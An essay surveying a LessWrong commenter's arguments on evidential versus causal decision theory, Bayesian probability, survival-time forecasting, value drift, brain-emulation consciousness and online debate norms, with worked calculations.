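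Shpitser gave the example of two chains, *a* → *b* → *c* and *a* ← *b* ← *c*. Both imply that *a* and *c* are independent once you know *b*, and both can produce the same table of frequencies. The table is accurate whichever chain is true, so nshepperd couldn't dismiss it as "garbage in". Shpitser said that another graph had the same independences as the HAART graph but different causes, and that nshepperd's procedure would give the wrong answer for it.

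Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defended a view close to nshepperd's on LessWrong, and Shpitser's example came up again in the comments. A reply that is probably Christiano's pointed out that the two chains stop being equivalent when you add your own decision. For example, "fire causes smoke, which sets off the alarm" and "the alarm causes smoke, which starts a fire" can fit the same records. But if you add an arrow from your decision to press the test button to the alarm, pressing the button doesn't change the probability of fire in the first graph and raises it in the second. An agent that believes the first graph can press the button and condition on having pressed it without expecting a fire.

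This answers the formal objection but leaves a practical one. You can't work out which graph is right from records in which nobody ever pressed the button, so you have to press it and see, or bring in an assumption from elsewhere. In Shpitser's problem, the random assignment of the first course serves the same purpose as pressing the button, and the known policy helps with the second. Shpitser is right that the table is not enough without them, and nshepperd in effect concedes this by appealing to common sense.

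Christiano's general argument was that EDT and CDT agree if your beliefs contain all the independences that your causal graph implies and you condition on every input to your decision as well as on the decision itself. If you already know all the direct causes of the act, the act gives you no further evidence about them, so P(*o* | *a*) and P(*o* | do(*a*)) are equal. Christiano thought that such statistical relationships were all an EDT agent needed from causality. The two theories would still disagree when somebody else can predict your decision accurately, or when an identical agent faces the same choice.

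The second condition is the weak point, because people don't know every input to their decisions. One comment on the post, possibly Christiano's own, called its treatment of this "wrong or at least badly incomplete". In the hospital example, suppose a doctor forms an impression of how ill a patient looks and is influenced by it exactly as the doctors in the table were, but doesn't notice. Deciding to treat is then real evidence that the case is severe, raising the probability from 50% to 80%, and the EDT calculation again compares 41% with 22%. A doctor who notices the impression can condition on it, as in the tickle defence. CDT cuts the arrow from the impression to the decision, so it gives the drug either way. This seems a good practical reason to prefer CDT.

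### When the best act is to do nothing

Conditioning on confounders is the usual way to make EDT imitate CDT. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this can't always work, using a case with no confounder to condition on. In the example, your computer mostly runs well but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairing computers. Leaving it alone won't change how it runs, while tinkering will probably make it worse, so you should leave it alone. You can work this out without exact probabilities.

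Vassend's formal version is a machine that works only if two switches, U and X, are in the same position. U is up about half the time, and X usually follows it. If X matches U 90% of the time, a figure added here for illustration, the machine works 90% of the time. If you force X into either position, it no longer follows U, and the machine works only about half the time. In CDT, doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged, so the machine still works 90% of the time.

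An EDT agent has trouble stating this. Its overall probability that the machine works must be the average of its probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. If the overall probability is 90%, and it is also 90% given that you do nothing, it can't be 50% given that you interfere, because the average would then be below 90%. Vassend concludes that an EDT agent can't hold both that doing nothing makes no difference and that interfering makes things worse. The proof also assumes that you give interference a nonzero probability. If you are certain you will leave the machine alone, interference has no weight in the average and both claims can be true.

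The obvious solution is to lower the overall probability. If there is a 10% chance that you will tinker, the machine has an 86% chance of working overall and a 90% chance if you do nothing. Vassend thinks this has a real drawback, because you can no longer set your overall expectation from the machine's past record, and your forecast for the machine now depends on a forecast of yourself. The drawback looks small, because the past record comes from a machine that people left alone. It is therefore evidence about what happens when you leave the machine alone, and somebody who might tinker should be a little less confident.

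nshepperd's method would add your decision to the graph as a new node with an arrow to X, and Vassend agrees that conditioning on this node then favours doing nothing. The complaint is about how you fill in the numbers. You start with one distribution for the undisturbed machine and use causal reasoning to derive a second one that includes your acts. If EDT may borrow that much, Vassend argues, it can copy any verdict of CDT by setting P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)), and the debate loses its point.

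nshepperd's rule doesn't have quite that much freedom, because the probabilities have to be true of the agent's own situation. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that copied CDT's figures would have to believe that its choice says nothing about the prediction, which is false if the predictor is reliable. But this restriction concerns whether the probabilities are accurate, and it does nothing to keep causal reasoning out of them. Philosophers who adopted EDT in order to do without causation, as many of its early defenders did, would get little help from nshepperd's version.

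## Comments on probability, values, minds, AI and debate

Outside decision theory, nshepperd wrote about probability, human values, consciousness and how people should argue online.

### A coin that has already landed

nshepperd couldn't see a difference between "a 50% chance of heads" before a coin toss and the same claim after the coin has landed but nobody has looked. Some people think the meaning changes because the landed coin is already either heads or tails. nshepperd replied that in both cases you don't know the result, and there are some odds at which you would be willing to bet. This is the Bayesian view, in which a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something.

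nshepperd added one qualification. If the coin has already landed, you should become less willing to bet at all as time passes, because the person offering the bet may have looked at it.

Suppose somebody offers you a bet on an unseen fair coin in which you win $11 or lose $10. On average, you expect to gain 50 cents. But if there is a probability *q* that the person has looked and is offering the bet only because you would lose, your chance of winning falls to (1 − *q*)/2, and refusing is better once *q* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The offer is evidence about the coin, even though you had no reason to favour heads or tails before it was made.

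Someone who believes in physical chances can accept all of this as betting advice. They would only add that the landed coin no longer has a 50% chance of being heads, whatever you believe about it. The comment is about how to bet and doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### How long something will last

*Survival Times and Probabilities*, the unsigned note that nshepperd probably wrote, addresses the harder question of how long a web service will keep running, given only how long it has run so far. nshepperd mentioned having written such a note in a reply to a more detailed treatment, probably Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (2022). Their rule gives the same answer as the note for something that has never failed, which makes the attribution a little more likely.

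The note begins with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has survived *N* periods without failing, the rule puts its chance of surviving the next one at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). A service that has lasted 10 years therefore has an 11/12 chance of lasting an eleventh. You can't find its chance of lasting 10 more years by raising 11/12 to the tenth power, because each year it survives is further evidence that it is durable. The chance rises a little every year, and most of the terms cancel:

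11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

That is about 52.4%. But if you count the same 10 years as 120 months, the answer is 121/241, or about 50.2%. The choice between years and months is only a convention, so it shouldn't affect the forecast.

It does so because Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible chance of surviving one period as equally likely. If you apply it to months, you start with even odds that the monthly chance is below 50%, and a service with a 50% monthly chance has about a 0.02% chance of lasting a year. If you apply it to years, you start with much more optimistic odds, because you give the service an even chance of having a yearly survival chance above 50%.

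The note avoids this by using continuous time. It assumes that the service has a constant hazard rate *a*, meaning a fixed probability of failure per unit of time as long as it is still running. The chance of lasting a further time *x* is then e^(−*ax*). Nobody knows *a*, so the calculation has three steps:

1. Start with a prior, which is a distribution for *a* before you take the service's age into account. The note uses *w*e^(−*wa*) and lets *w* shrink to zero, which makes all hazard rates equally plausible.
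2. Update on the fact that the service has lasted a time *y*. High hazard rates make this unlikely, so they lose weight, and the distribution becomes *y*e^(−*ay*). Its average is 1/*y*, or 0.1 failures a year after 10 years.
3. Average the chance of surviving a further *x* over this distribution:

P(survives *x* more | has survived *y*) = ∫ e^(−*ax*) × *y*e^(−*ay*) d*a* = *y*/(*y* + *x*)

The integral runs over all hazard rates from zero upwards. After 10 years, the service has a 1/2 chance of lasting 10 more, a 1/4 chance of lasting 30 more and a 1/10 chance of lasting 90 more. The unit no longer matters, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two times. Laplace's rule approaches the same answers as you divide time into shorter periods.

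The median remaining lifetime therefore equals the current age, but the expected remaining lifetime is infinite. The expected value is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future moment, and *y*/(*y* + *x*) falls too slowly for that sum to be finite. For the 10-year-old service, the total is about 24 years if you stop counting after a century, 46 if you stop after 1,000 years and 115 if you stop after a million. Each tenfold extension adds about 23 years. These years come from hazard rates very close to zero, which the prior allows and 10 years of survival can't rule out, so the median is a more useful forecast.

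A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. It would give a 90-year-old person an even chance of reaching 180, because it ignores that people become more likely to die as they age. The flat prior also discards anything you know about similar cases, so it gives a service launched yesterday an even chance of closing by tomorrow. In the note, a simple way to include such knowledge is to keep *w* above zero, which has the same effect as *w* extra years of observed survival. With *w* at 10, the 10-year-old service has a 2/3 chance of lasting another decade, though its expected lifetime is still infinite.

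The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without hazard rates, while thinking about a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. If you come across something at a random point in its life, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If its current age is *y*, it will last at least *x* more if that fraction is no more than *y*/(*y* + *x*). The Wall was eight years old, so it had an 8/28 chance, or about 29%, of standing for another 20 years, which it did. The same argument applies to quantities other than time. If you pick a random house on a street and it is number 40, there is about an even chance that the street has more than 80 houses.

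Critics have replied that Gott's rule isn't universal, and the main difficulty is knowing when a case is a random sample. A wedding guest, for example, doesn't see the marriage at a random point in its duration. Yuan had raised much the same problem about the smoking lesion.

### Values and habits

In another thread, nshepperd replied to a post about value drift by a writer whom other commenters call Gordon. *Value drift*, a short LessWrong reference page, defines the term as changes over time, often unintended, in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. Gordon found it odd to worry about this.

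Gordon argued that your brain registers an altruistic act as good, which makes you more likely to act that way again. On this view, a "value" such as altruism is only a habit that somebody notices afterwards, not something you can have the way you have a possession. If effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, lose interest when their lives change, Gordon would let them leave. Gordon also suspected that the wish to keep an AI's values fixed came partly from confusion about values and partly from fear of change.

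nshepperd thought that the first step proved too much. Gordon had asked whether you could "grab altruism and hold onto it", or find it in the mind separate from other thoughts. But you can't pick up a belief either, and people still have beliefs. Judging from Gordon's answer, nshepperd's other examples included the colours of objects and the concepts in books. People who talk about values don't usually assume that values are basic ingredients of the world, so showing that they aren't doesn't turn them into habits.

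This seems right. A smoker who wants to quit has a habit that conflicts with something they value. Gordon could call the wish to quit another habit, that of judging smoking bad, but would then have to explain why the smoker wants that habit to override the smoking.

nshepperd's more important objection was that Gordon had misunderstood the worry. People who worry about value drift are thinking of *idealised* values, roughly the ones you would hold if you knew more and had thought for longer. If a good moral argument changes your mind, it brings your opinions closer to those values, so it isn't drift in this sense. nshepperd agreed that effective altruists should be free to change in that way. The worrying cases are ones like a cosmic ray that alters your brain or a hacker who rewrites a program. Afterwards, you or the program would pursue something else, and would be worse at achieving what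 you would have wanted on reflection. nshepperd wrote that these were "the kind of problems we worry about with AI".

Gordon replied that idealised values were an even more confused idea than values, since they are further from anything that happens in a brain. Gordon was nervous about using such a construct to justify a policy because it could easily become "unhinged from reality".

nshepperd's distinction works well for moral arguments and cosmic rays, but many changes fall between the two. Suppose somebody stops giving to charity after taking a demanding job and having children. Nobody has refuted their reasons for giving, and nothing has damaged their brain. To decide whether this is drift, you would need to know what they would want after full reflection, and that is exactly what Gordon doubted anyone could establish.

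The worry about AI depends less on hard cases like this. One commenter in the thread pointed out that the practical argument against value drift is weak for most people, whose future values don't control the world, but stronger for an AI with a lot of influence. Another thought that human values change in human ways, while an AI's would almost certainly drift towards things that are worthless to us. Neither point depends on a precise account of anybody's idealised values.

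nshepperd's remark in this thread is the only comment found under that handle on AI risk or on whether developers should release their models openly. Publishing code for GPT-2 isn't evidence of a view on either subject.

### Whether a brain emulation would be conscious

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that copies a person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Chris Hallquist asked LessWrong readers how sure they were that such a program would be conscious. Hallquist thought it probably would be, but worried that the truth might be something nobody had thought of.

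Yudkowsky was willing to stop worrying if an emulation passed two tests. The simulated synapses, the junctions between neurons, would have to behave like biological ones, and the emulated person would have to report no difference. The commenter Juno_Watt objected that an emulation could pass both tests without being conscious. A silicon copy differs from a brain below the level of the synapse. If consciousness depends on those differences, the copy might lose it and still call tomatoes red, because the same simulated synapses would fire.

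The reply to this was probably nshepperd's. Copies of the thread omit the commenter's name, but nshepperd defended the reply when somebody challenged it. The commenter argued that people talk about consciousness *because* they are conscious. Nobody would program a faithful emulation to imitate such talk, so if it starts talking about consciousness on its own, either it does so for the same reason or something extremely unlikely has happened. The commenter also imagined switching off the consciousness in every synapse of the philosopher David Chalmers's brain without changing the brain's behaviour. Chalmers would go on writing the same papers about why physical processes come with experience, so consciousness could have played no part in producing them.

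Another commenter asked whether an emulation that had lost consciousness might keep talking about it from memory. nshepperd thought this was possible, but expected the emulation to say something like "I seem to have suddenly stopped being conscious". The original person wouldn't have said this, so the copy wouldn't be faithful. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Consciousness is one of the causes of what people say about it.
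2. An emulation that lacks consciousness lacks this cause, so it will sooner or later say something different.
3. A faithful emulation says what the original person would have said.
4. A faithful emulation is therefore conscious.

nshepperd made the first step an explicit condition. You can reject it, but you then have to accept that your consciousness has nothing to do with your saying that you are conscious.

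The second step is more doubtful. The commenter wedrifid pointed out that some people with brain damage can't recognise what they have lost, even when somebody proves it to them. An emulation might similarly lose both consciousness and the ability to notice the loss. Yudkowsky accepted this, but still expected the emulation to become much worse at writing philosophy about consciousness. That would be enough for nshepperd's argument, which needs only some difference in behaviour.

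Juno_Watt's better objection compared the brain to a kidney. A dialysis machine does a kidney's work without nephrons, the kidney's tiny filters, but this doesn't mean that nephrons do nothing in a kidney. In the same way, consciousness might cause talk about consciousness in a brain, while some other mechanism causes the same talk in silicon. The second step would then fail, because the emulation would have a substitute for the missing cause. Another commenter replied that engineers design dialysis machines to replace what a kidney does, whereas a piece-by-piece copy of a kidney that left out an important type of cell wouldn't work.

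If consciousness lies in the pattern of signals between neurons, the emulation has copied it. If it depends on the biological material, the emulation has replaced that material with something that sends the same signals, and nobody could detect the change from its behaviour. nshepperd's argument doesn't rule out the second possibility but makes it look strange, because the pattern of signals shared by the brain and the emulation would still be enough to explain everything people say about their experiences.

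Some scientists accept that consequence. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch support, measures how much the whole of a system influences its parts while they keep their separate functions. According to the theory, a conventional digital computer would not have human-level consciousness whatever program it ran. An emulation could then behave exactly like the original and still be unconscious.

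A related argument involves replacing somebody's neurons with chips one at a time. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would at some stage have only faint experiences but sincerely describe them as vivid, which seems implausible. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't require a particular material, but thinks it can be resisted, partly by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries. It could then be indeterminate at some stages whether the person is conscious at all.

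nshepperd didn't think that giving the right answers was enough by itself. In the same thread, one commenter imagined replacing a person with an enormous database that stored an answer to every possible question. Another asked why this couldn't be conscious, given that neurons also perform only simple operations. nshepperd answered that "transistors do not solve chess problems", although a computer made of them can. The same reasoning would make rocks candidates for consciousness, since they too consist of many simple parts. What matters is how the parts work together, which is why the argument about emulations requires a copy of the brain's structure as well as its conversation.

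nshepperd also thought that people sometimes changed the subject when they discussed consciousness. On the Effective Altruism Forum, nshepperd, in *All of nshepperd's Comments + Replies*, asked whether experts really disagreed about insect consciousness, or whether some had redefined the word to mean easier things such as planning and spatial awareness. The post's author, Max Carpendale, answered that experts had strong intuitions on both sides. Brian Tomasik, another commenter, thought that most of them did mean subjective experience, but saw no sharp line between that and ordinary mental abilities. nshepperd's question was a fair one to ask, though it offered no evidence that the experts in question had made the switch.

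### Questions that authors don't answer

Other comments concern what writers owe to readers who ask questions. These comments seem to come from a dispute that began when somebody asked what a post meant by "authentic".

One participant asked why an author should have any obligation to reply. nshepperd's reason was that if nobody gives a satisfactory answer, readers will justifiably conclude that there isn't one and judge the post accordingly. The author will also have failed to communicate, which defeats the purpose of posting.

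How much readers should conclude from silence depends on why authors stay silent. Suppose you think there is an even chance that an author has a good answer. If 60% of authors with a good answer would post it, silence lowers that chance to about 29%. If only 10% would, silence lowers it to about 47%. nshepperd asked EDT's critics to consider where a correlation came from, and the same question applies here. Silence is stronger evidence when an author has answered all the other comments than when the author rarely returns to a thread.

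nshepperd also disliked the practice of guessing at an author's meaning before asking about it. If you don't understand a word, a list of wrong definitions adds nothing to saying so, and everybody then wastes time on the definitions. nshepperd compared one such procedure to "a random walk in concept space". That is too harsh as a general rule, because even a wrong guess can let the author see where the misunderstanding lies. It is a better criticism of guesses that the reader has no reason to believe.

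A LessWrong moderator raised a different objection, that anyone who asks a question to expose an author's ignorance would do better to argue openly that the author is ignorant or mistaken. nshepperd's view was "the exact opposite", because an author can easily dismiss an argument that a problem exists, whereas a failure to answer a simple question is evidence that readers can judge for themselves. nshepperd added that a question is more appropriate when you don't yet know whether there is a problem. This second reason is stronger, since a reader who is honestly confused has no accusation to make.

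The moderator still thought the disputed comment had done more harm than good, partly because other people had asked the relevant questions more productively. nshepperd replied that without it, nshepperd would not have written one of the later comments. That is a reason to count the comment's indirect benefits, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how the question was put. Another participant blamed some of the friction on written discussion, where people can't hear each other's tone of voice.

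The thread also contained a different way to test an unclear word. One reader had replaced "authentic" with "healthy", and another took this as a guess at the author's meaning. nshepperd took it to show that "authentic" had no content, because the post was just as convincing after the change. Yudkowsky had used a similar technique, replacing words with their opposites to expose sentences that carried no information. The test is useful but can mislead, because two words with clear meanings may fit an argument equally well. For example, "Gold is heavy, so it will sink" is just as convincing with "lead" in place of "gold".
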